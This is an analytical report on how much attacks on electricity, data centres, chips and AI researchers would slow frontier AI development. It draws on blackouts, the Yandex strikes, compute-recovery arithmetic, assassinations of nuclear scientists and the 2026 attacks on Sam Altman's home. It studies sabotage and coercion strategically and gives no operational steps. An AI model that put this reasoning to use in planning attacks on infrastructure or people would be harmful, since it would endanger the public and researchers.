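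The imagined attack, which leaves a hundred million people without electricity for a week, would be roughly 5,000 times as large as the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, measured in person-hours without power. The attack comes to about 17 billion person-hours. The 2015 blackout affected 225,000 customers and comes to about 3.4 million person-hours, if each customer represented two or three people and all of them went without power for the full six hours. Many customers got power back sooner, so the true ratio is higher.

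GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor basis for deciding when AI companies should adopt expensive safeguards specific to it. It thinks attacks that did $10 billion of damage would be considerably easier and might be a more useful threshold. The larger attack has no precedent, but GovAI says the most capable states might already be able to carry it out. A forecast of a long national blackout caused by hackers alone still goes far beyond anything that has happened.

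### What accidents do

On 10 July 2024 a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, caused several brief voltage drops. Protective equipment inside the data centres switched them to their own backup supplies. In less than two minutes the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, more than the largest AI site could draw in November 2026. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid, published a review of the incident in January 2025.

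There was no blackout inside or outside the data centres. The grid suddenly had too much power for its remaining customers, so voltage and frequency rose, and operators had to bring the voltage down. Staff then reconnected the data centres to the grid by hand over several hours. NERC was more worried about other customers than about the data centres, because a bigger simultaneous disconnection might cause wider instability.

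The incident lasted seconds and affected a very large amount of computing capacity, but it seems to have stopped little or none of the computing. A rival that deliberately caused a similar disturbance could endanger the public power supply without slowing the AI project it was worried about.

An accident that reaches the computers is much worse. In September 2025 a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took about 700 public systems out of service. Two weeks later officials had restored fewer than half of them. Civil servants permanently lost 858 terabytes of files from a shared storage system that had no separate backup. South Korea is a rich country with excellent engineers, and no enemy was interfering with the repairs.

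After both the Daejeon fire and the Yandex strikes, some services returned within days and others took weeks, and a small part of the data was permanently lost because no other copy existed. Yandex restored its main services sooner than the South Korean government did, despite losing three sites. Although war makes repairs harder, preparation can have a larger effect on how quickly services return.

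### Whether any attack has interrupted frontier training

No attack is publicly confirmed to have stopped a frontier training run. The AWS sites in the Gulf served businesses and the public, and none of the reported losses involved a leading AI developer's training. The Berlin and North Carolina blackouts affected areas where no leading developer trains its models. The cyberattacks on Ukraine happened years before anyone built a data centre for today's kind of frontier AI.

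The closest case is Yandex, which has had supercomputers in data centres that were attacked. Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that the company's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin, were in the data centres at Sasovo and Vladimir, and that Yandex uses them to train AI models including YandexGPT.

A few days after the strikes, four specialists told T-invariant, an independent Russian science publication, that they were convinced Yandex's computing capacity had been seriously damaged. T-invariant's article, which Meduza republished as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), reported that all three machines were out of service indefinitely, that cleaning them could take months, and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years.

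The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reported that on 26 October Yandex said none of the three supercomputers was damaged. The company said it had moved them to safer places and would use them to train language models again once they were running. Neither account is fully reliable, because the specialists were judging from outside and Yandex had an obvious reason to reassure customers and investors. Yandex's is probably closer to the truth, since the company could inspect its own machines and admitted other embarrassing losses. If so, the specialists greatly overestimated the damage within days of the attack. A government trying to work out how far it had set back a rival could make the same mistake.

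Even on Yandex's account, the machines were unavailable for more than two weeks. Any training under way on them must have stopped, though Yandex has not announced that it lost a run or postponed a model. Yandex spent part of that time moving undamaged computers because Ukraine might attack again. An estimate based only on destroyed equipment would leave out the time spent on such a move. This kind of delay depends on the victim expecting further strikes, which is much more likely in a war than after an isolated act of sabotage.

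Yandex's three supercomputers are small by frontier standards. When the company introduced them in 2021, they had fewer than 4,000 older Nvidia GPUs, together about as powerful as 1,200 H100s. Yandex may have expanded them since, but the largest AI site in November 2026 had roughly 900 times their original computing power. A company can move three supercomputers of the original size by lorry to spare rooms elsewhere in the country. Nobody has ever had to move a million chips at short notice, and there may be no other building with enough power and cooling for them.

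The wartime cases may exaggerate the effect of sabotage, because Iran and Ukraine could strike repeatedly and did not have to hide their involvement, and because Russia has trouble buying replacement chips. They may also understate it, because AWS and Yandex mostly had to move ordinary online services, which run in many small pieces and often have copies elsewhere. A large training run needs a great many chips working together, and a developer that lost its biggest site might have nowhere else to run it.

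## How far lost electricity would delay frontier AI

Nobody has measured how much an attack would delay frontier AI, so estimates come from models and arithmetic. In most, the delay is much shorter than the time damaged sites would stay closed. The most likely exception is a power shortage that also delays new data centres.

### Why an outage usually lasts longer than the delay

A six-month power loss at a developer's largest site would set its research back six months only if all the research happened there, none of it could move, no new chips arrived, and nobody found a better way to use the chips that still ran.

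A developer can start by reassigning its own chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, give an example of how a company might divide its compute. About 64 per cent goes on making models more capable, 19 per cent on serving customers and most of the rest on safety research and misuse filters, with 7 per cent idle. Such a company could lose 15 per cent of its compute and keep its research at full strength by giving up about four-fifths of the chips that serve customers. Few companies would want to, since customers pay for the research, but one that thought it was close to superintelligence might.

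A developer that lost electricity could also rent some of the AI compute that the leading developers don't use, but other customers are already using those chips. According to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to process them. The developer would have to outbid existing customers, and the chips it rented would probably be scattered over several sites. Scattered chips are better suited to experiments, which are mostly small, than to a large training run.

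Better algorithms also help, cutting the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. But researchers need compute to find those improvements, so losing enough of it would slow their progress.

### How quickly new chips make up a loss

The AI industry is growing so fast that its existing chips are a small part of what it expects to own in a few years. A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a country's compute is due to double every T months, and an attack destroys a fraction s of it once. If the country had 1 unit before the attack, it planned to have 2^(t/T) units after t months. It will now have 2^(t/T) − s, provided that purchases continue as planned. It is back to 1 unit when 2^(t/T) = 1 + s, which happens after

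T × log₂(1 + s) months.

If compute doubles every ten months (T = 10), a country that loses 30 per cent of its compute regains its old level in 3.8 months, and one that loses 90 per cent regains it in 9.3 months. Even a total loss would take only ten months to replace, because the country was already going to buy as much compute in that time as it owned before the loss.

A doubling time of ten months matches growth in the record for power at a single site, not growth in total compute. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the recovery times fall to 2.6 and 6.5 months. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown a little more slowly since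 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year.

Individual developers can grow even faster. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and that its compute spending is quadrupling each year while OpenAI's is tripling.

Regaining the old level is not the same as catching up, since by then the country had planned to own more. The delay that matters is the extra time it takes to reach whatever amount of compute a dangerous capability requires. If that amount is K times the stock before the attack, the delay is T × log₂(1 + s/K). With T = 10, it shrinks quickly for capabilities that were further off:

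| Compute required | When the country planned to have it | Delay after losing 30% | Delay after losing 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before the attack | Already had it | 3.8 months | 9.3 months |
| 2 times as much | 10 months later | 2.0 months | 5.4 months |
| 4 times as much | 20 months later | 1.0 month | 2.9 months |
| 8 times as much | 30 months later | 0.5 months | 1.5 months |

These figures are too low if progress depends on all the experiments a country has run, not just on the chips it currently has. Counting total compute used over the years raises the 2.9 months in the table to about 4.7. Better algorithms would shorten the delay. If they kept improving threefold a year, they and new chips would together restore a country's ability to train a given model about two months after a 30 per cent loss and six months after a 90 per cent loss.

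The main weakness of these calculations is that they assume chip purchases will continue as planned. That requires chip factories to keep producing, companies to keep paying, and data centers to have enough power for the new chips.

### The July 2026 model

A quantitative model published in July 2026 estimates how much losing compute would delay American and Chinese progress towards superintelligence. It covers the destruction of chips, so it probably overestimates the delay from a power cut that leaves them intact.

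The model measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given ability, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The author first sets how much effective compute a dangerous system would need, using milestones from the AI Futures Project. One of these is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones.

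The forecast of each country's compute combines Romeo Dean's projection of the world total with national shares taken mostly from Epoch AI's data. China's share starts at about 14 per cent and falls to 9 per cent by the time of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will have partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote access to chips. The rate of software progress comes from the AI Futures Project's model, in which more compute leads to faster improvements in algorithms.

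The author then removes some of a country's compute on a chosen date, reruns the projection, and counts the extra months the country needs to reach the target. The runs differ in how much compute the country loses, whether the supply of new chips also falls, whether the losses continue, and whether the government gives the remaining compute to one developer.

A single loss of 50 to 90 per cent of existing compute changes the overall timetable very little, because so much new compute arrives afterwards. Continuing losses have a much larger effect. In the most extreme runs, the country loses 90 per cent of its compute at the start and then 90 per cent of whatever it adds each month, which in practice would mean open war. Yet an attack in the last year before superintelligence does not cause more than three years' delay in any run.

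The paper's summary gives a looser range of roughly one to five years. The two statements are compatible if the longer delays come from earlier attacks, but three years is the better figure for a government that waits until superintelligence looks close. Most governments would wait. According to the paper, an attack achieves most when AI is least developed, and at that stage a government has little evidence to justify something so dangerous. The modelled attacks are also very large, hitting several dozen targets inside a nuclear-armed country, so even the modest delays would involve great danger.

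The attacked country can also adapt. In some runs of the model, the government takes nine-tenths of the surviving compute, and of all later additions, and gives it to the leading developer to use only for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a large one-off attack, even one that also reduces the supply of new chips. For example, if the leading developer used 15 per cent of the country's compute before an attack that destroyed 80 per cent of the total, nine-tenths of what survived would be 18 per cent of the original total, more than the developer had before. After some of the milder attacks, the leading project ends up ahead of where it would have been without the attack.

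That result is probably too favourable to the defender. Taking over other companies' data centres would need legal authority, and their owners would resist. The surviving chips would be of different makes and spread across the country, so engineers could not simply join them into one machine. Still, a government whose territory had just been attacked would have strong public support for emergency measures, and even a half-successful takeover would recover much of the loss.

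### How much depends on software

The delays in the July model depend on a forecast of software progress that its makers have since revised. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts for the superhuman AI researcher to earlier dates, and all of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They were responding to an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times that rate.

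Other forecasters using similar methods get quite different dates. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the same group's model but assumed that AI systems would be slower to learn one kind of research judgement, telling whether a good test score reflects real value. Changing this one uncertain assumption moved the forecast arrival of AI that can do nearly all office work from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month difference is longer than most of the delays that a one-off attack produces in the arithmetic above.

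Faster software progress could make sabotage either more or less effective. Developers would make up for lost chips sooner. But as AI systems take over more of the research, a company would need its chips to do the researchers' work as well as to run experiments. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that as AI improves, extra compute increasingly provides extra speed and manpower. Human researchers can still analyse old results and plan new experiments during a blackout, but a developer that had automated its research would lose that work too.

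### When the chips survive

Losing electricity leaves most chips intact, so they can be used again when the power returns. Suppose a country loses power to 30 per cent of its compute for three months, and everything else goes to plan. The lost compute equals 0.9 months of the country's total use at the rate when the outage began (0.3 × 3). If progress depends on total compute used, and use doubles every ten months, a capability due at the end of the outage would arrive about three weeks late. A capability due 20 months after the outage began would arrive about one week late, because the country would by then be using four times as much compute each month and could make up the shortfall faster.

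This treats all computing time as interchangeable, which it isn't. If the 30 per cent included the only site big enough for a particular training run, that run would stop for three months while smaller experiments elsewhere carried on. The capability might still arrive nearly on time if developers could reach it another way, such as by doing more post-training on an existing model.

A longer shortage could do more harm by delaying new data centres. The crews and equipment needed to connect them would be busy with repairs, and a government that was rationing electricity might refuse new connections altogether. If no new compute could start up for six months, the country would fall six months behind its plan, even if every existing chip kept running. It might catch up quickly if factories had kept making chips, because the chips would be waiting in warehouses. If buyers had cancelled their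 orders and factories had cut production, most of the six-month delay would be permanent.

Frightened investors could cause a similar delay without any further damage. PitchBook, a firm that collects data on private investment, warns in *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) that trillions of dollars of spending on AI data centres carry growing geopolitical and security risks. Suppose an attack destroyed nothing but made investors cautious enough that compute doubled every 15 months instead of every ten. The country would reach four times its present compute after 30 months instead of 20. That ten-month delay is more than three times the delay in the table from a single loss of 90 per cent.

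Nobody knows whether investors would react so strongly. Pure DC halted its Gulf investments during a war, which is little evidence of how American investors would respond to one unexplained blackout. The description of the July model acknowledges that attacks would put off private investors and their insurers, but the model assumes that the attacked country keeps to its original schedule whatever it costs. A government that considered AI vital might well pay for that. If it didn't, the delays would be longer than the model estimates. The model also leaves out any loss of staff.

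### Anthropic's six-week pause

A decision by Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much delay an interruption to training causes when the chips keep running. On 30 November 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. He said this would give it time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). No particular incident prompted the decision.

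The AI Futures Project modelled this pause and found that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). On these numbers, every two or three weeks of interrupted pre-training would delay progress by about a day.

The ratio is so low mainly because Anthropic stopped only the pre-training of one model, and the rest of its research continued. Its researchers could keep running experiments and improving existing models, and presumably they could use some of the chips set aside for the new one. When pre-training begins, it will benefit from what they have learned in the meantime.

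Amodei sees the pause as a much bigger setback than that. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced the pause, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Amodei is measuring how far a company falls behind its competitors, while Lifland is measuring how much later somebody builds a dangerous system. A company can lose six weeks while that date barely moves, so a rival that feared superintelligence would care about Lifland's figure, and Amodei's would matter to one that wanted to hurt a particular company.

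Scaling up two to three days would be the wrong way to estimate the effect of a national power loss. Anthropic's competitors kept working during its pause, while a national loss would hit several developers at once and leave them all trying to rent from the same reduced supply of computing power. Chips without power can't run experiments, so ordinary research would stop along with pre-training. Anthropic also chose when to stop and could prepare. A sudden outage at one developer's largest site would fall somewhere between the two cases.

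A national loss could also change the balance between countries. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the United States has received about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent. If the United States lost half its share, it would still have more than three times as much as China. If it lost 90 per cent, it would have about 7 per cent of the original world total and fall behind China until it rebuilt. Parrack puts the American advantage higher, at about nine to one, and considers it more important than a lead of a few months in research. On that view, China would gain little from a brief interruption that left most American chips intact.

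### Lawful delays as a yardstick

Laws, voluntary limits and ordinary obstacles to construction also slow AI development, and some of them could delay it as much as sabotage. Larsen and Dean propose that companies use no more than 15 per cent of their compute to make models more capable. This would cut research compute by about three-quarters from the 64 per cent share in their example. They roughly estimate that such a limit, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", the rapid improvement they expect once AI systems can build their own successors.

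That is a smaller share than the 90 per cent losses in the July model, but the limit would stay in force. New chips quickly make up for a single loss, whereas under a permanent limit most new chips go to other uses. The companies would also keep their chips and could use them to serve paying customers.

A mandatory wait before a developer can use a new model in its own research would have a smaller effect. Amodei has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay it by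 37 days if developers followed it throughout.

These delays are longer than a single wait because each new generation of models has to wait. They are still fairly short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the two policies, since a compute cap slows research immediately and a deployment lag has more effect later. A blackout resembles a compute cap that ends when power returns.

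All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or people using its model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimates are more useful for comparing kinds of interruption than for predicting dates.

Queues for grid connections and local opposition can keep compute from arriving as effectively as an attack, though nobody intends them as attacks on AI. With a doubling time of ten months, a country plans to add about 1.3 times its current stock of compute over the next year. If connection queues, planning disputes and lawsuits held back a fifth of that, the country would end the year short by 26 per cent of its starting stock, just as it would if an attack had destroyed 26 per cent of its compute on the first day. The fifth is only an illustration, but an American official worried about falling behind China should probably take slow permits about as seriously as saboteurs.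 Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure, and delayed construction would use up part of it.

Developers can foresee these obstacles and plan around them, for example by building the gas plants that the IEA describes, but they get no notice of an attack. The obstacles also make an attack harder to recover from, because a developer that has waited years for one grid connection can't quickly get another. And they make the effects of sabotage harder to judge. If a rival's new site opened eight months late, the saboteur would struggle to tell how much of the delay it had caused and how much was due to a missing permit.

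Delays of the same length may also differ in value for safety research. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary. A year gained through a limit on compute would leave companies free to share safety research and let auditors in. According to the July model, a year gained by force would probably be far less useful, because the attacked country would move its projects into hardened facilities under military control and concentrate on the capabilities most likely to defeat the attacker.

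## What attacks on scientists and AI staff do to research

The July 2026 model of attacks on compute leaves out any loss of people. The closest precedent for killing, coercing or frightening away a rival's researchers is in nuclear research, where governments have been attacking each other's scientists since the Second World War. Specialists still disagree about how much these attacks achieved.

### Eighty years of attacks on nuclear scientists

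The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. They summarised these cases in June 2025 in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*. The total includes cases in which no one died. In the earliest cases, Allied and Soviet forces raced to capture German scientists, partly to stop Hitler from building a bomb and partly to use the scientists' expertise themselves.

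At least four countries have targeted scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union carried out others. Since 1950 the victims have most often worked for Egypt, Iran or Iraq. Some attacks were meant as warnings. In 1980 Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, allegedly bombed the home and firm of an Italian engineer to deter Europeans from helping Iraq. States rarely admit to such attacks, so it is less certain how many each country carried out than what the overall pattern is.

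In one of the best-known plots, American intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to hear the German physicist Werner Heisenberg lecture in Zurich during the Second World War. The historian Wellerstein (2012) writes in *Assassination as Non-Proliferation* that Berg was to shoot Heisenberg if anything in the lecture suggested that Germany was close to an atomic bomb. Berg decided not to shoot. Germany was far from a bomb, so killing Heisenberg would not have delayed one.

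Israel killed nuclear scientists on a much larger scale than before when it attacked Iran in June 2025. Jordan and Whitlark count 14 or more deaths, the Israeli military named 11, and media reports bring the total to almost 20, though some of those people had no known link to weapons work. For the period between 2007 and the 2025 war, Jordan and Whitlark count ten Iranian nuclear scientists killed, while the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studies the spread of nuclear weapons, counts six. These counts probably differ because the two sources disagree about which deaths were assassinations and which jobs belonged to the weapons programme.

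Jordan and Whitlark point out that earlier attackers usually targeted one scientist at a time, in secret. In 2025 Israel killed many scientists at once, bombed Iran's nuclear sites in the same campaign, and immediately claimed responsibility.

### Whether the killings slowed Iran

Most of the specialists who wrote about the earlier killings thought the attacks achieved little. William Tobey, who served on the US National Security Council under three presidents, considered the possible benefits "modest at best" (Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets*). He thought an assassination might delay a weapons programme and leave the attacker some deniability, but would not halt the work, because such programmes involve "hundreds of key people" (quoted by Krzyzaniak (2020), in *Four ways the killing of Iran's nuclear scientist will undercut US national security*).

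Krzyzaniak was writing a few days after the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom many regarded as the architect of Iran's nuclear programme. Bruce Riedel, who had worked at the CIA for 29 years, argued that the killing was not a devastating blow because the programme was too mature to depend on any one person. Jordan and Whitlark, who looked at more cases, similarly think that removing experts may delay a bomb but is unlikely to destroy a programme, and could make a government want the bomb more.

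The Institute for Science and International Security agrees that Iran could manage its earlier losses, but argues in *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* that the 2025 losses were different. Nine of the 11 scientists Israel named had worked on the Amad Plan, Iran's secret weapons project of the early 2000s, and at least six had been senior managers in the organisation that succeeded it. They knew how to run such a project as well as how to do the physics. Israel also tried to stop Iran from replacing them. It used social media to warn a much larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, offered rewards to informants, and destroyed a copy of the project's archive.

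The Institute's own evidence also shows why the loss might be smaller than it looks. The 11 men were 60 years old on average, and ten held university posts, where some had trained younger people for decades. One had supervised dozens of master's and doctoral theses. The Institute describes these universities as a pool from which the secret programme could recruit. Minutes from 2003 show the project's leaders agreeing to document their past work and keep good staff, so they had recognised the danger of losing knowledge more than 20 years before the attacks. The president of a Tehran university that lost five scientists said that recovery would take time, but that Iran could replace them.

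Nobody can yet say who is right, because Israel killed the scientists while it was bombing their workplaces. If Iran now needs longer to build a weapon, the cause might be the missing experts, the wrecked laboratories, the lost documents or the fear of informers. Losing both experts and laboratories may also delay a programme by more than the two losses would separately, because experienced people can rebuild a ruined laboratory and less experienced people can learn in a working one. The war that began in early 2026 has made the effects of the 2025 attacks even harder to isolate.

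The effect of the killings of 2010 to 2012 is also hard to measure, even though there was no bombing in those years. Iran roughly doubled its number of installed centrifuges between 2010 and 2013. But centrifuges enrich uranium, and several of the murdered scientists probably did other work, such as designing the weapon. Stuxnet and heavy sanctions were also slowing the programme at about that time. Most importantly, Iran may not have decided to build a bomb, in which case the killings could not have delayed its completion.

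### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Much of this dispute is about tacit knowledge, which is what people know from practice but have not, or in some cases could not, put into words, such as a surgeon's feel for tissue. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had built one.

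If a weapons programme depends on unwritten knowledge, killing the people who have it does more damage than burning their papers. Wellerstein thinks such killings could be more disruptive than sanctions or even blowing up facilities. He argues that if three leading scientists of the Manhattan Project had died in 1943 or 1944, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by August 1945, because they knew a great deal about the whole project that was not written down and kept up the morale of thousands of people. Their deaths would have mattered less in 1941, when others could have taken their places, or in July 1945, when the work was nearly done.

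This is a judgement about three exceptional people in one wartime project, and it cannot be tested. But it shows why the number of staff is a poor guide to a project's resilience. Wellerstein thinks the organisation's structure matters more. A large project can be fragile if most of its staff depend on a few people who understand how everything fits together, while even a small one can be robust if many people share that understanding.

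Tobey and the Institute may therefore both be right, but about different programmes. Secrecy concentrates knowledge in fewer people. The Institute thinks Iran's fear of leaks left the fullest understanding of its latest work "only in the heads of a few". A government that sealed off an AI project against spies would run the same risk, which it could reduce by training more people in each part of the work and keeping good records.

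### How well the comparison fits AI

AI researchers have tacit knowledge too, much of it from failed experiments that nobody wrote up. But frontier AI is less secretive and more competitive than nuclear weapons design, and its knowledge is spread more widely.

Methods spread quickly between AI developers. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which used a similar approach, and published the model and a description of the method. The idea could not have stayed with a few people in San Francisco for long. Nuclear weapons designers, by contrast, publish nothing comparable about their best work.

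Staff move between AI developers about as freely as ideas do. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2024 OpenAI lost its chief scientist, chief technology officer and chief research officer, and it kept releasing stronger models. This is good evidence that a large developer can survive losing famous people, but it probably slightly understates the harm of losing them to an attack. Someone who resigns can hand over their work and answer questions afterwards, and their knowledge stays in the field, usually at a competitor.

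Meta offered some AI researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026). Salaries like these measure what a person is worth to a company that is trying to beat its competitors. If hiring someone puts Meta three months ahead, that may justify an enormous salary, even if the first superintelligence arrives on almost the same day whoever employs them. If the leading American developer stopped work completely, the second would probably reach the same point within a few months, and could hire most of the first one's staff.

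A large staff also makes losses easier to absorb. Anthropic had about 2,500 employees in early 2026, though only some of them were researchers. Suppose a developer has 500 researchers and loses a tenth of them to competitors in an ordinary year. It is then replacing about one a week and must have some way of passing on what they knew. The damage is further limited because colleagues can use a departed researcher's share of the chips for their own ideas, though they may choose worse experiments.

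The biggest difference from nuclear weapons is that AI systems now do some of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

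These figures cover tasks that people chose to give to agents after deciding what was worth doing, so they don't mean that OpenAI could manage with half its researchers. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress. But in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. On either account, frontier development still depended on people in autumn 2026, but less than it had a year earlier.

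If that trend continues, attacks on staff will have less and less effect on research. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to be most alarmed when AI systems take over research entirely, which is also when human researchers would matter least to the speed of the work. Those researchers would still be the ones who could notice that something was going wrong and stop it. An attack that drove them away could leave the project moving almost as fast, with less supervision.

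These differences suggest that violence against individuals would delay AI less than it delayed nuclear programmes, where the delays were modest by most accounts. No one has measured this, and a very secretive government project could be easier to disrupt than today's companies.

### Pressure without violence

A state has many ways to interfere with a rival's staff that don't involve hurting anyone, and they would affect research in different ways.

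The threat to staff that supporters of MAIM expect is coercion of insiders, for example through relatives at home. If the insider only passes on information, the victim's research continues at the same speed and the attacker's gets faster. This helps a country that wants to catch up, but not one that wants the whole race to slow down. An insider who spoils experiments could cause some delay, but only while still employed, and the developer could limit the harm by repeating experiments that gave surprising results.

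The search for such a person may do more damage than the person does. Colleagues stop sharing results, managers restrict access, and anyone with family in a rival country comes under suspicion. American authorities took away the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's security clearance in 1950 because they suspected him of being a communist. He left for China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles. The suspicion gave China his expertise, which was much more valuable than any secrets he might have passed on if he had stayed. This is one reason to be cautious about vetting.

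Recruitment also removes a researcher from a rival, usually legally, when a company or government offers a better job. Unlike killing, it gives the new employer what the old one loses, so it moves progress from one place to another without slowing it much. Governments and companies sometimes respond by restricting travel. In 1951 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, worried that the Soviet Union might kidnap or kill its scientists in Europe. According to Wellerstein, it began reviewing trips by people who knew the most sensitive secrets. When nearly two dozen people with high clearances received invitations to a physics conference in Copenhagen, officials considered having the State Department stop them from going, though Wellerstein doubts that this happened. Travel limits protect people but cut them off from colleagues abroad, and a capable researcher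 who resents the limits may look for work elsewhere.

Fear of attack might make people quit even if no one is attacked. Israel evidently hoped in 2025 that fear would have this effect. Krzyzaniak was sceptical that it would in Iran, where scientists had known since 2010 that their work could get them killed and had carried on. They may not have had much choice. Hecker and Milani note in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists* that Iran's government has intimidated and imprisoned these scientists over the past four decades.

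AI researchers in the United States can resign, and some could afford never to work again. Axios cites a report that 600 OpenAI employees recently sold stock worth $6.6 billion, an average of $11 million each. Fear might therefore make staff quit an American laboratory more readily than an Iranian one. But people who quit a threatened company could take their skills to a less conspicuous one, and those most worried about AI might leave first.

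Animal research in Britain and the United States offers some evidence of how intimidation affects civilian science in peacetime. Activists threatened researchers and their families in the 1990s and 2000s. A few scientists gave up their experiments, and threats helped to halt construction of an Oxford laboratory for more than a year, though it opened in 2008. By then Parliament had created new offences to protect animal research, and leading organisers of one campaign soon went to prison for years. Some people suffered a great deal, but researchers still use animals in both countries.

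### The attacks and threats of 2026

Private individuals, rather than states, committed the known violence against AI staff in 2026. The most serious case began on 10 April, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to part of a gate and injured nobody.

Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. In an affidavit in *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) states that Moreno-Gama had tried to break in and had told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. He was allegedly carrying an anti-AI document that discussed "our impending extinction", advocated killing, and named executives and investors at several AI companies.

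Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which legally includes incendiary devices and carries up to ten years. The local federal prosecutor said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). San Francisco's district attorney added state charges, including attempted murder and attempted arson (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026), which carry sentences from 19 years to life (CP24, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026).

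Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty. At a hearing on 8 July his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)). In June police were looking into whether somebody had helped him (Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026)). Nothing in the charges suggests that a foreign government was involved.

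Two days after the fire, two people in their twenties allegedly fired a gun at Altman's house from a car. Police soon caught them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels to the Industrial Revolution* that it was unclear whether they had meant to target him. The shooting is therefore poor evidence of a campaign against AI executives, although many headlines treated it as a second attack on Altman.

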